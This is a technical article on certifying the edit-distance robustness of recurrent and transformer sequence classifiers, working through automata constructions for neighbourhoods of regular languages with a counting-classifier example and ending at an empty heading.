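# Certifying the robustness of sequence classifiers with edit-distance neighbourhoods of regular languages

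## Classifiers as sets of words, finite automata and edit distances

A sequence classifier is a program that takes a finite string of symbols and returns a label. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. A classifier is robust on a set of inputs if changing a few symbols in any of them never changes the label. Robustness is hard to establish because a long input has an enormous number of variants that differ from it by only a few symbols, and the set of inputs may be infinite.

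*Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing the inputs with a finite automaton, a simple kind of state machine. Another automaton can then describe all the edited inputs, and robustness can be checked by testing whether one set of strings lies inside another. The procedure learns a small automaton that approximates the neural network, checks that automaton exactly, and then compares it with the network on random strings.

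### Words and the classifiers that sort them

An alphabet Σ is a finite nonempty set whose elements are called letters. A word is a finite sequence of letters, the empty word included. Σ* is the set of all words over Σ, and a language is any subset of Σ*.

The letters can be symbols of any kind. For a program file they might be the 256 possible bytes, and for a web shop's records they might be types of event, such as "log in" or "pay". In language processing, the alphabet is the set of words or subwords that the model knows (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*). Because this can make "word" confusing, Bollig (2026) mostly avoids the term for the inputs of recurrent networks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. From here on, "word" has its automata-theoretic sense, so a whole email is one word and "invoice" may be one of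 its letters.

A binary classifier R assigns 1 (positive) or 0 (negative) to every word, and its language L(R) is the set of words to which it assigns 1. A neural network and an automaton can therefore both be treated as sets of words, and one can ask whether one set contains the other. To treat classifiers this way, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) make two assumptions in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, the journal version of the 2021 paper: the inputs come from a finite alphabet, and the classifier is binary or "one-vs-all". The one-vs-all case covers classifiers with several labels by giving each label its own language. For a program that sorts news into sport, politics and weather, the language for sport is the set of articles labelled sport, and articles with any other label count as negative.

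The running example is a toy called the counting classifier, which labels a word over the letters a and b positive if it has at least as many a's as b's. For example, aba is positive and bab is negative.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) classifies a word by keeping a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and updating it once per letter. Each letter is encoded as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that letter's position and 0 everywhere else, so with two letters, a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1). In the simplest design, the new state is h_t = f(A·(h_{t−1}, x_t) + b), where x_t is the current letter's vector, the matrix A and vector b hold the trained weights, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. After the last letter, an output layer turns the state into a score, and the word is positive if the score reaches a threshold. In Bollig's example of a spam filter, the user picks the threshold to balance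 missed spam against lost mail. Raising the threshold shrinks L(R). A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with a more elaborate update rule.

A transformer processes the letters of a word in parallel instead of one by one. It assigns each letter a vector that depends on the letter and its position, then passes the vectors through layers that can update each one using the others. The final vector at one chosen position, usually the last, determines a probability. In the convention that Strobl and colleagues describe, the transformer accepts the word if this probability is at least 1/2.

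These design differences affect which languages a network can learn. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with both architectures on several formal languages. On PARITY, where the label depends on whether one letter occurs an even or odd number of times, the LSTMs scored 100% in every run, while the best transformer scored 52.1%. On a language that requires counting, the best LSTM also scored 100%, but the LSTMs averaged 86.9% over all runs and the transformers averaged 53.6%. L(R) therefore depends on the particular trained network, and it may be quite different from the language the designers intended, even when they could specify that language exactly.

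### Finite automata

One can view an RNN as a state machine with infinitely many possible states, one for each value of the hidden vector. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a state machine with a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of final states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and letter. The automaton accepts a word if reading it from q₀ ends in a final state.

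For example, an automaton can have two states, Even and Odd, where Even is both the start state and the only final state. The letter a leaves the state as it is, and the letter b switches to the other state. On the word abba, the automaton passes through Even, Even, Odd, Even, Even, and accepts. On ab, it ends in Odd and rejects. Its language is the set of words with an even number of b's, a version of PARITY.

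A language is regular if some DFA recognises it. Every finite language is regular, since an automaton can have a separate path for each word. A cap on input length would make all languages finite, and therefore regular, which would erase most of the distinctions between them. Strobl and colleagues therefore insist on inputs of unbounded length.

The language of the counting classifier is not regular. If a DFA recognised it, the states reached after n b's and after m b's would have to differ whenever n is smaller than m, because adding n a's makes the first word positive and leaves the second negative. The DFA would therefore need infinitely many states. Khmelnitsky and colleagues observe that the languages of RNNs are seldom regular in practice either, but regular languages can still describe useful sets of inputs. Their example is XML, the markup format with nested opening and closing tags.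 The valid XML documents over a fixed set of tags do not form a regular language, but a regular language can describe the documents in which every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it.

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several transitions, or none, for the same state and letter. It accepts a word if at least one path for that word ends in a final state. Nondeterminism often makes automata smaller and easier to write. For example, an NFA needs only four states to accept the words over {a, b} whose third letter from the end is b. The start state loops on both letters and also has a transition on b to the second state. Two more transitions, each on any letter, lead through the third state to the final state, which has no outgoing transitions.

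NFAs recognise exactly the regular languages, as Michael Rabin and Dana Scott showed in 1959 with the subset construction. This builds a DFA whose states are sets of NFA states. After each prefix of the input, the DFA's state is the set of all states the NFA could have reached. An NFA with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, so the DFA can be exponentially larger, and sometimes no smaller DFA exists. In the example just given, a DFA must track the last three letters and needs 8 states. If the condition concerns the twentieth letter from the end, an NFA needs 21 states and a DFA needs 1,048,576.

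Regular languages are convenient for verification because a few operations on them are mechanical:

- **Complement.** Swap the final and non-final states of a DFA. This fails for an NFA, where the same word may have one path to a final state and another to a non-final one, so an NFA has to go through the subset construction first.
- **Intersection and union.** Run two DFAs side by side, with pairs of states as the new states. A pair is final if both members are final (intersection) or if at least one is (union). Automata with m and n states give at most m·n pairs.
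- **Emptiness.** Treat the automaton as a graph and search it from the start state. The language is empty exactly when the search reaches no final state. The time is proportional to the number of states and transitions.

L(A) is contained in L(B) exactly when the intersection of L(A) with the complement of L(B) is empty. To check this, one builds an automaton for the intersection and searches for a path from an initial state to a final state. If there is such a path, its letters form a counterexample to inclusion. When B is nondeterministic, complementing it is the step that takes the most computation.

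No such recipe exists for neural networks in general. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN of a simple type, whether it labels any word positive. The proof shows that these networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata (automata whose transitions have probabilities), for which the same question is undecidable. The difficulty comes from infinite sets of words. For a finite set, one can in principle run the network on every word, though the set may be far too large.

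### Counting edits

The Hamming distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. If the lengths differ, the distance is infinite, so it counts only substitutions.

The Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes, is the least number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. To compute it for words u and v, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of u and the first j letters of v. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since the only sensible course is to delete or insert everything. For i and j both at least 1, D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

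- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes the i-th letter of u;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts the j-th letter of v;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two letters agree and 1 if a substitution is necessary.

For u = aba and v = bab the table fills up row by row:

| | empty | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **b** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

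The bottom right cell is the smallest of 1 + 1 (from above), 1 + 1 (from the left) and 2 + 1 (from the diagonal), which is 2. Tracing the choices back gives two edits, inserting b at the front of aba to get baba and then deleting the final a. The Hamming distance between the same two words is 3, because they differ at every position. The gap grows with length. If u is ab repeated fifty times and v is ba repeated fifty times, their Hamming distance is 100 but their Levenshtein distance is still 2.

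Both are metrics, meaning that they are zero only for identical words, they are symmetric, and the distance between two words is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Both also depend on the choice of alphabet. Mistyping one character may change how a language model splits the text into subwords, which can then amount to several edits over the model's alphabet of subwords.

### Why edits, and not small numeric changes

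Researchers who study image classifiers usually ask whether the label stays the same when the brightness of every pixel changes slightly. This makes sense for images because a slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel. But a slight change to the one-hot vector of a letter gives a vector that encodes no letter. For example, if a is encoded as (1, 0), then (0.98, 0.03) cannot occur in an email or program file, and rounding it to the nearest letter gives back a, which undoes the change. Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, so no two letters are closer than any other two. Changing the brightness also keeps the number of pixels fixed, whereas inserting a letter lengthens the word and shifts everything after it.

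Numeric perturbation remains the right model for some sequences, such as audio, which is already numeric. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) certifies LSTM speech classifiers by enclosing the possible values inside the recurrent cells in polyhedra.

Edits are realistic perturbations of discrete sequences because both accidents and adversaries can produce them. A typo substitutes, drops or adds a character. An attacker can insert bytes that never run into malware to try to evade a detector without changing the program's behaviour. Event logs pick up irrelevant entries, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues model in two examples, a communication protocol and a shopping site, by adding a letter called dummy to the alphabet and measuring distance by the number of dummies inserted. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) had already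 combined automata with a distance between strings, using DFAs as the reference for correct labels and the distance to compare an RNN with them.

### Testing, attacking and certifying

The counting classifier labels the word aaaab positive. A tester would try some edited versions and check whether the label stays positive. An attacker would look for one edited version that is labelled negative, and with two edits would find bbaab. A certificate must cover all edited versions. For a single edit, this is easy because the word has three more a's than b's, and a substitution can reduce this surplus by at most 2, an insertion or deletion by at most 1. Every word at distance 1 from aaaab therefore has a surplus of at least 1 and is positive.

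A successful attack proves that a classifier is not robust, and anyone can check the result by rerunning the classifier on the word found, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness because a better search might have succeeded. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using learned automata to guide tests towards inputs on which a network generalises badly, which can help with the search.

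Random testing is likely to miss rare failures. A text of 100 lowercase letters has about 2.5 billion variants within three substitutions. If exactly one of them fools the classifier, a thousand variants drawn at random have roughly a 1 in 2.5 million chance of including it. Such tests can bound how common failures are under the chosen sampling distribution, but the bound does not rule them out.

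A certificate in the strict sense rules out errors on every word in the r-neighbourhood N_r(L), the set of words within r edits of an input in the given set L. Researchers also use "certification" more loosely. For example, the 2021 method's positive results rest partly on random sampling. Many strict methods replace the network with a coarser description that covers everything the network might do, but may also allow errors that the network never makes. Such a method can therefore fail to certify a classifier that is perfectly robust.

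## Defining robustness on a regular set of inputs

The definition that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use starts from three choices: a distance between words, a set L of inputs, and a radius r, which is a whole number. The distance is a function dist that assigns every pair of words a number from 0 upwards, or infinity. It must be a metric, as the Hamming and Levenshtein distances are, so it has to satisfy the three axioms of identity (dist(u, v) = 0 exactly when u = v), symmetry and the triangle inequality. The r-neighbourhood of L is then

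N_r(L) = {v ∈ Σ* : dist(u, v) ≤ r for some u in L}.

If L is a single word, N_r(L) is the ball of radius r around it. If L is larger, N_r(L) is the union of the balls around its members. Since only identical words are at distance 0, N_0(L) is L itself, and N_r(L) contains L for every r. By the triangle inequality, applying s edits to a word in N_r(L) gives a word in N_{r+s}(L). If L is regular, N_r(L) is also regular under either of these two distances, which is the reason for choosing a regular L.

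Now let R be a binary classifier and L a regular language with L ⊆ L(R), so that R labels every word of L positive. An adversarial example is a word in N_r(L) \ L(R), which means that it lies within r edits of L and R labels it negative. R is robust on L at radius r, in the exact sense, if no such word exists:

N_r(L) ⊆ L(R).

### The counting classifier

L must be regular but L(R) need not be, so the definition applies to the counting classifier, whose language is not regular. For example, L can be {aⁿ : n ≥ 3}, that is, aaa, aaaa and so on, with the Levenshtein distance.

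We first work out N_r(L). Suppose a word v has p a's and q b's. Turning v into a word of L takes at least q edits, because every b must be removed and one edit removes at most one b. It also takes at least 3 − p edits, because the result needs at least three a's and one edit adds at most one. The larger of these two numbers is enough, because we can change every b into an a and then insert more a's if the word still has fewer than three letters. So N_r(L) consists of the words with at most r b's and at least 3 − r a's.

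For r = 1, these are the words with at most one b and at least two a's. All of them are positive, so the classifier is robust. The surplus argument for aaaab gives the same result, since every word of L has at least three more a's than b's and one substitution lowers this surplus by at most 2.

For r = 2, the neighbourhood consists of the words with at most two b's and at least one a. A negative word has more b's than a's, so the only negative words in the neighbourhood are those with one a and two b's, namely abb, bab and bba. Each comes from aaa by two substitutions. Any other pair of edits to aaa lowers the surplus of a's over b's by at most 3, which gives a tie at worst, and ties are positive. Two substitutions in aaaa also give a tie at worst.

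If the task is to compare the numbers of a's and b's, the classifier labels all three of these words correctly. They are still adversarial examples, because the definition compares the classifier's answers only with each other, not with a correct answer. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* instead assumes an oracle that gives the correct label of every string, and it allows perturbations of a string x only up to the distance of the nearest string with a different correct label. A perturbed string is then an adversarial example only if the oracle gives it the same label as x and the network does not. Under that definition, the counting classifier has no adversarial examples for its own task, but somebody has to supply the oracle. Khmelnitsky and colleagues don't use an oracle, so whoever chooses L and r has to judge whether the label should stay the same throughout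 N_r(L).

### Rewriting the condition with complements

The verification procedure in Khmelnitsky and colleagues checks inclusions of the form L(R) ⊆ L(A), where L(R) is the network's language and L(A) is the language of a specification automaton A. Robustness is instead the inclusion N_r(L) ⊆ L(R), with the regular set N_r(L) on the left and the network's language on the right.

Taking complements fixes this. For any two sets of words, X ⊆ Y holds exactly when Σ* \ Y ⊆ Σ* \ X. Let R̄ be the inverted classifier, defined by R̄(w) = 1 − R(w), so that L(R̄) = Σ* \ L(R). Then

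N_r(L) ⊆ L(R) exactly when L(R̄) ⊆ Σ* \ N_r(L).

The language of the inverted classifier must lie inside a regular specification, the set of words outside the neighbourhood. A word violates this inclusion exactly when R̄ labels it positive and it belongs to N_r(L), which makes it an adversarial example for R. Inverting the network only requires flipping each answer, but complementing the neighbourhood can take more work because it requires a DFA.

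In the running example, the inverted classifier labels a word positive if it has more b's than a's. The specification for r = 2 contains the words with at least three b's or no a. The classifier is not robust at r = 2, because abb, bab and bba are positive words outside the specification, and they are the only ones. For r = 1, the specification contains the words with at least two b's or fewer than two a's. The classifier is robust at r = 1, because every word with more b's than a's has either at least two b's or one b and no a.

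*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) had already used this device to look for false negatives, which are words that a network should accept but rejects. For a network trained to recognise XML documents, one complements an automaton for the documents in the network's training data and inverts the network's outputs. The 2021 paper applies the device to robustness by treating N_r(L) as another set of words that the network has to accept.

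### When the inputs have a negative label

The mirror case is a regular L that R labels negative throughout, so that L ∩ L(R) is empty. An adversarial example is then a word in N_r(L) ∩ L(R), and exact robustness means that this intersection is empty, or equivalently

L(R) ⊆ Σ* \ N_r(L).

This already has the network on the left, so nothing needs to be inverted. For a malware detector that labels harmful files positive, the mirror case covers harmless files that a few edits turn into false alarms, while the original case covers harmful files that a few edits hide.

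The two cases need not give matching results, even for a classifier that looks symmetric. Take L = {bⁿ : n ≥ 3} for the counting classifier. By the same argument as before, N_r(L) now consists of the words with at most r a's and at least 3 − r b's. At r = 1 every such word has more b's than a's, so the classifier is robust. At r = 2 there are eleven adversarial examples where the positive side had three:

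- the two words with one a and one b;
- the three words with two a's and one b;
- the six words with two a's and two b's.

The extra eight are all ties. Ties are classified as positive, so an attacker starting from a negative word only has to reach a tie, while one starting from a positive word has to go past a tie.

### What a regular L adds to a single test input

Most work on certifying classifiers certifies one input at a time. In *RS-Del* (2023), for example, which obtains certificates by deleting letters at random, a robustness certificate for an input x guarantees that the prediction is constant on the edit-distance ball around x. This is the case L = {x}. If L is instead any regular language, one certificate can cover infinitely many inputs.

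Suppose a web shop records each visit as a sequence of events, and a classifier labels the sequences as normal or suspicious. A normal visit might consist of "log in", then any number of "view" and "add to basket" events in any order, then "pay" and "log out". A DFA with a handful of states recognises this format, but the format allows more than a billion different logs with exactly thirty events in the middle, and there is no limit on the length. Certifying them one by one is impossible. The inclusion N_2(L) ⊆ L(R), with "normal" as the positive label, covers every log of this format and every version of it in which the recording software has lost, duplicated or confused up to two events. (Whether a log that has lost its "pay" event should still count as normal is another matter.)

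Bollig states a similar property for networks whose inputs are vectors of numbers. It requires every vector within a given perturbation bound of a member of a set, such as the images in a training set, to get the same class as that member. The set may contain images of several classes. Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead require one label for the whole of L. If a log format contains both normal and suspicious visits, one has to split it into two regular languages by hand, because the set of words in L that the network labels positive need not be regular.

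Exact robustness requires no separate check that L ⊆ L(R), even when L is infinite. Since L is part of N_r(L), the inclusion N_r(L) ⊆ L(R) already implies L ⊆ L(R). If the network mislabels a word of L itself, that word is a counterexample with zero edits. If the DFA for L accepts a counterexample, the failure is an ordinary classification error.

In their robustness tests on two artificial languages, Khmelnitsky and colleagues always took L to be a single word, so those tests did not try out the definition on infinitely many inputs.

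### The dual form

One can also look at robustness from the classifier's side. Instead of starting from L and moving outwards, start from the words with the wrong label and ask how close they come to L. For any set of words K and any symmetric distance,

N_r(L) ⊆ K exactly when L ∩ N_r(Σ* \ K) = ∅.

If the inclusion on the left fails, some word u in L and some word v outside K satisfy dist(u, v) ≤ r. Since dist is symmetric, dist(v, u) ≤ r, so u lies within distance r of the complement of K and belongs to the intersection on the right. Conversely, if the intersection contains a word, the same steps in reverse show that the inclusion fails.

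With K = L(R), the dual form describes all the inputs on which R is robust. Take L(R) and remove every word within r of its complement. What remains is

Σ* \ N_r(Σ* \ L(R)),

the set of words whose whole r-ball is positive. Call it the robust core of R at radius r. R is robust on L exactly when L lies inside the core, so the core is the largest set of positive words on which R is robust.

For the counting classifier, the quickest way to make a positive word with surplus s negative is to substitute b's for a's, since each substitution lowers the surplus by 2. (The empty word has no a to replace, but inserting a single b makes it negative.) At most r edits therefore fail to make the word negative exactly when s is at least 2r, so the core at radius r consists of the words with at least 2r more a's than b's. At r = 2 the surplus must be at least 4, which excludes only aaa from {aⁿ : n ≥ 3}.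 Checking the original form of the condition yields the three words that fool the classifier, and checking the dual form yields the one input they come from. The table gives both for the first few radii.

| r | Words in N_r(L) | Adversarial examples | Words of L outside the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no b, at least three a's | none | none |
| 1 | at most one b, at least two a's | none | none |
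| 2 | at most two b's, at least one a | 3 | aaa |
| 3 | at most three b's | 20 | a³ to a⁵ |
| 4 | at most four b's | 76 | a³ to a⁷ |

The neighbourhood is infinite at every radius, but it contains only finitely many adversarial examples, because each has at most r b's and even fewer a's. The last column also shows a drawback of making one statement about a whole language. The word aⁿ on its own tolerates ⌊n/2⌋ edits, so a word of 100 a's tolerates 50, but L is robust only at radius 1 because it is only as robust as its weakest member, aaa. A larger radius requires a smaller L. For r = 2, removing aaa is enough.

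Some classifiers have an empty core even at r = 1. One is the two-state automaton that accepts words with an even number of b's, since a single edit can change the number of b's in any word by one. The 2018 rule-extraction paper measures a related quantity for seven standard regular languages: the edit distance from a string to the nearest string of the same length with the other label, averaged over both labels. For strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the average is 1.00 at every length it lists, from 8 to 14. A higher average does not guarantee a nonempty core. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, the average is 2.51 at length 8 and 4.00 at length 14, but the core is empty at r = 1 because it depends only on the accepted strings, each of which is one substitution away from a rejected one. The rejected strings raise the average because many of them contain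 several 0s.

If K is regular, then so is its core under the Hamming or Levenshtein distance, and one could compute the core once and compare many input languages with it. The original form is more convenient for the procedure of Khmelnitsky and colleagues. Their learned automaton changes each round while L stays fixed, so it makes sense to build N_r(L) once and reuse it.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also defines robustness as an empty intersection. The ball around a single numeric sequence v must not intersect the complement of the automaton's language. This ball contains the sequences at distance strictly less than δ from v, so a counterexample at distance exactly δ does not count. The strict inequality makes no difference for edit distances, which are whole numbers, because "less than r + 1" then means the same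 as "at most r".

The proof of the dual form relies on edit distance being symmetric. *AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on certified robustness for sequence classifiers, points out that this symmetry fails when deletions are allowed without insertions, or insertions without deletions. Suppose that only deletions are allowed, and take the counting classifier with L = {a} and r = 2. Deletions can turn a only into the empty word, and both words are positive, so the classifier is robust. But two deletions turn the negative word abb into a, so a lies in the 2-neighbourhood of the negative words, and the dual form gives the wrong answer. To correct it, one must instead remove the words from which r edits can reach a negative word.

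In their experiments with dummy letters, Khmelnitsky and colleagues measure distance by the number of dummies inserted. Taken literally, this distance counts only insertions, so it violates their symmetry axiom. Counting deletions of dummies as well restores symmetry, and it leaves N_r(L) unchanged as long as the words of L contain no dummies. The formula for N_r(L) doesn't use symmetry, so it works with either distance.

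### Allowing a small probability of error

No algorithm can decide exact robustness for every RNN, even when L ⊆ L(R) is certain. To see this, take any network T over the alphabet Σ and add a new letter c. Let R label every word that contains c positive and treat all other words as T does. Let L be the set of words that consist of c followed by any word over Σ. L is regular, and R labels all of it positive. Deleting the c takes one edit, so N_1(L) contains every word over Σ, and R is robust on L at radius 1 exactly when T labels every word over Σ positive. This is the same as asking whether the inverted T labels no word positive, and Bollig's undecidability theorem rules out a general algorithm for that question. (The probabilistic automata behind that theorem can handle c by moving to a final state and staying there, so R is a network of the same type.)

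Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore define a weaker property. Fix a number ε between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution Pr on Σ*, for instance one that draws letters one after another and stops at each step with a fixed probability. R is ε-adversarially robust with respect to L and r if

Pr(N_r(L) \ L(R)) < ε,

that is, if the adversarial examples have total probability below ε. When R labels L negative, the condition is Pr(N_r(L) ∩ L(R)) < ε. Exact robustness implies ε-adversarial robustness for every ε, since the probability is then zero.

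## Why the neighbourhood of a regular language is regular, and how large it gets

Khmelnitsky and colleagues state without proof that N_r(L) is regular whenever L is regular and the distance is Hamming or Levenshtein. The usual proof turns a finite automaton for L into one for N_r(L). The construction also gives the size of the new automaton, which matters because a robustness check has to search it.

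### An automaton that counts edits

Let A be a DFA for L with state set Q, start state q₀, final states F and transition function δ. We build an NFA B that reads an edited word v. Its states are the pairs (q, j), where q is a state of A and j is a number from 0 to r. B can reach (q, j) if the part of v it has read so far can come, by j edits, from some word that takes A from q₀ to q. B starts in (q₀, 0), and (q, j) is final whenever q is final in A. From (q, j) there are four kinds of move:

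- Match: B reads a letter x and goes to (δ(q, x), j).
- Substitution: B reads x and goes to (δ(q, y), j + 1) for some letter y other than x. The original word had y where v has x.
- Insertion: B reads x and goes to (q, j + 1). Nothing in the original corresponds to x.
- Deletion: B reads nothing and goes to (δ(q, y), j + 1) for some letter y. The original had y at this point, and v has lost it.

Once j equals r, only matches remain. For the Hamming distance, one keeps only the matches and substitutions, and for the distance that counts added dummy letters, one keeps only the matches and the insertions in which x is the dummy.

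A deletion is a silent move, meaning that B changes state without reading a letter. Silent moves make the construction easier to follow, but one can remove them afterwards by giving each state a copy of the letter-reading moves of every state it can reach through silent moves, and making it final if any of those states is final. This adds transitions but no states.

To prove the construction correct, take any v in N_r(L) and a word u in L within distance r of v. Tracing back through the distance table for u and v, as we did earlier for aba and bab, gives a left-to-right list of steps that turns u into v with the fewest edits. Each step is a match, a substitution, an insertion or a deletion, and B has a move of the same kind. Along the path these moves form, the first component of B's state tracks A's state as A reads u, and the second counts the edits. The path therefore ends in (δ(q₀, u),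 dist(u, v)). This state exists because the distance is at most r, and it is final because u is in L.

Conversely, suppose B accepts v along some path. Following the path, we write down x for each match, y for each substitution or deletion, and nothing for an insertion. The result is a word u that takes A from q₀ to a final state, so u is in L. The path also describes how to turn u into v with j edits, where j ≤ r. The distance between u and v is therefore at most j, so v is in N_r(L).

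If A has n states, B has n·(r + 1). The construction also works when A is an NFA, with a move for each possible successor. *Descriptive Complexity of the Hamming Neighborhood of a Regular Language* (Povarov, 2007) used it for the Hamming distance. *Descriptional Complexity of Error Detection* (Ng, Rappaport and Salomaa) explains that this size cannot be improved in general. For every r and every n greater than r, there is an n-state NFA over two letters whose Hamming neighbourhood needs an NFA with at least n·(r + 1) states.

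A DFA for the web shop's log format needs four states, not counting the dead state, from which it can never accept. Twelve states, one for each pair (q, j) of a DFA state q and an error count j from 0 to 2, are therefore enough to accept every log of this format with up to two recording errors. It is also convenient to attach other information to these pairs, such as intervals that contain the network's hidden values.

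The number of transitions can be a bigger problem than the number of states. Over the 256 possible bytes, there are 256 × 255 = 65,280 ways to substitute one letter for another, and each state with j below r needs a transition for each of them. Povarov's version also lets a letter "replace" itself, which counts as one edit. This adds no new words, but it means that substitutions from a given state lead to the same set of states whichever letter is read, so that set can be stored once.

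### One edit to the word aba

For L = {aba}, the states of A, again excluding the dead state, are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which count the letters read so far. With r = 1, B has eight states, starts in (0, 0) and accepts in (3, 0) and (3, 1).

| State | Match | Substitution | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a to (1, 0) | b to (1, 1) | a or b to (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | b to (2, 0) | a to (2, 1) | a or b to (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
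| (2, 0) | a to (3, 0) | b to (3, 1) | a or b to (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (3, 0) | none | none | a or b to (3, 1) | none |
| (0, 1) | a to (1, 1) | none | none | none |
| (1, 1) | b to (2, 1) | none | none | none |
| (2, 1) | a to (3, 1) | none | none | none |
| (3, 1) | none | none | none | none |

The Hamming ball contains four words: aba, bba, aaa and abb. The Levenshtein ball contains these and eight more, for a total of twelve. Deleting a letter gives ba, aa and ab, and inserting one gives aaba, baba, abba, abaa and abab.

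B accepts ba by moving silently from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then matching b and a. It accepts abba along two paths, because either b can be the inserted one. It rejects bab, which is at distance 2 from aba. After the first b, B can be in (0, 1), (1, 1) or (2, 1). After the a it can be in (1, 1) or (3, 1), and after the second b only in (2, 1), which is not final.

### Transducers and repeated single edits

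A second proof uses a finite-state transducer, an automaton that writes letters as well as reading them. The transducer has states 0 to r, reads the original word and writes the edited one. In each state it can copy a letter, or it can move to the next state by substituting, inserting or deleting a letter. Its possible outputs on u are exactly the words in the ball around u. Transducers turn regular languages into regular languages, so N_r(L) is regular. Povarov (2010), in *Finite transducers and nondeterministic state complexity of regular languages*, proves a sharp upper bound on the number of NFA states needed after such a transduction.

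One can record a run of the transducer as a sequence of pairs, such as (a/b) for a substitution. Ng and colleagues call this an edit string. In their example, hiphop becomes lollipop in five edits, the fewest possible, by substituting l for the first h, inserting o, l and l, and deleting the second h. They also give an edit string with six edits for the same two words, so a pair of words can have several edit strings, just as B may have several paths for the same input.

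Running A and the transducer side by side gives the pairs (q, j) again, so the two proofs lead to essentially the same automaton. The transducer version separates the language from the errors, so it is easier to change which errors are allowed. For example, to let two neighbouring letters swap places, the transducer needs extra states that store one letter. Ng and colleagues point out that transducers can also model errors that come in bursts, and that the set of outputs is still regular even when it is not a neighbourhood under any metric. *An efficient algorithm for computing the edit distance of a regular language* (2014) also uses transducers, but to find the smallest distance between two different words of the same regular language.

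A third proof uses the construction only for r = 1. If r edits turn u into v, making them one at a time gives a chain of words from u to v, each within distance 1 of the one before. By this and the triangle inequality, applying N_1 r times to L gives N_r(L), so N_r preserves regularity if N_1 does. Building the automaton this way is inefficient, however, because each application doubles the number of states. Five applications give 32n states, while the direct construction with r = 5 gives 6n.

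The same chains limit how robust a classifier can be when L₁ is labelled positive and L₂ negative. If u in L₁ and v in L₂ are at distance 2r or less, some word on the chain between them is within r of both, and robustness at radius r would require that word to be labelled both positive and negative. A classifier can therefore be robust on both languages at radius r only if every word of L₁ is at least 2r + 1 edits from every word of L₂. One can check this condition before examining the classifier, because the edit distance between two regular languages is computable in polynomial time, as Ng and colleagues note.

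### Which distances preserve regularity

Calude, Salomaa and Yu (2002), in *Additive Distances and Quasi-Distances Between Words*, prove a more general result. They call a distance additive if, for all words u and v and every radius r,

N_r({uv}) = the union of N_s({u})·N_t({v}) over all s and t with s + t = r,

where the dot means that each word of the first set is followed by each word of the second. In other words, one can cut the original word anywhere and divide the edits between the two parts. For aba cut into a and ba, with r = 1, spending the edit on ba gives nine of the twelve words in the Levenshtein ball. Spending it on a adds ba, bba and baba.

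They prove that under an additive distance, every neighbourhood of a regular language is regular. This applies directly to the Levenshtein distance, and also to the Hamming distance if each insertion or deletion has weight r + 1, so that only substitutions are possible within radius r.

Each state of their automaton also pairs a state of A with a running cost, but the automaton has no silent moves. Each letter x of the edited word stands for a piece w of the original, at a cost equal to the distance between x and w. To accept ba as an edited version of aba, for example, the automaton reads b as standing for ab at cost 1 and then matches a. This works because, by additivity, each letter of the edited word can be matched separately with a piece of the original. The words at a given distance from one letter form a regular set, so one can work out which states of A they lead to. Only finitely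 many total costs up to r are possible, so the automaton is finite. The proof treats the empty input separately because it has no letter to stand for the deleted ones.

The theorem also holds for quasi-distances, under which two different words may be at distance zero. For example, if inserting or deleting spaces does not change the distance, the ball of radius 0 around a word is infinite but still regular.

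The paper's one mistake, which does not affect the theorem, is the claim that the prefix-Hamming distance is additive. This distance counts mismatches position by position from the left and adds the difference in length. The empty word is at distance 1 from a, and b is at distance 0 from b, so additivity would put b in the ball of radius 1 around ab. But b and ab differ at the first position and in length, so their distance is 2. Neighbourhoods under this distance are still regular, because one can build B to allow insertions and deletions only at the end of the word.

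A distance can therefore preserve regularity without being additive. Another example is the prefix distance, which counts the letters left in both words after their longest common prefix. Under this distance, yorkdale and yorkville are 9 apart, because dale has four letters and ville has five.

Without conditions on the distance, even the ball around a single word may not be regular. Let K be the language of the counting classifier, and let any two different words be at distance 1/2 if both are in K and at distance 1 otherwise. This is a metric, but the ball of radius 1/2 around any word of K is K, which is not regular. Calude and colleagues give the same construction for any non-regular language.

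The neighbourhood of a regular language may not be regular even if every ball is finite. Calude and colleagues take the prefix-Hamming distance over the letters a, b and c, and raise the distance between aⁿbaⁿ and aⁿcaⁿ from 1 to 3/2 for every n. The result is still a metric, and all its balls are finite. Let L be the regular language of all words with exactly one b and no c. The word aⁿcaᵐ is within distance 1 of L exactly when n and m differ. A finite automaton cannot compare two unbounded numbers, so the 1-neighbourhood of L is not regular.

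Under an additive distance, the neighbourhood of a context-free language is also context-free. The context-free languages are a larger class than the regular languages and include the set of valid XML documents over a fixed set of tags.

### A radius that grows with the word

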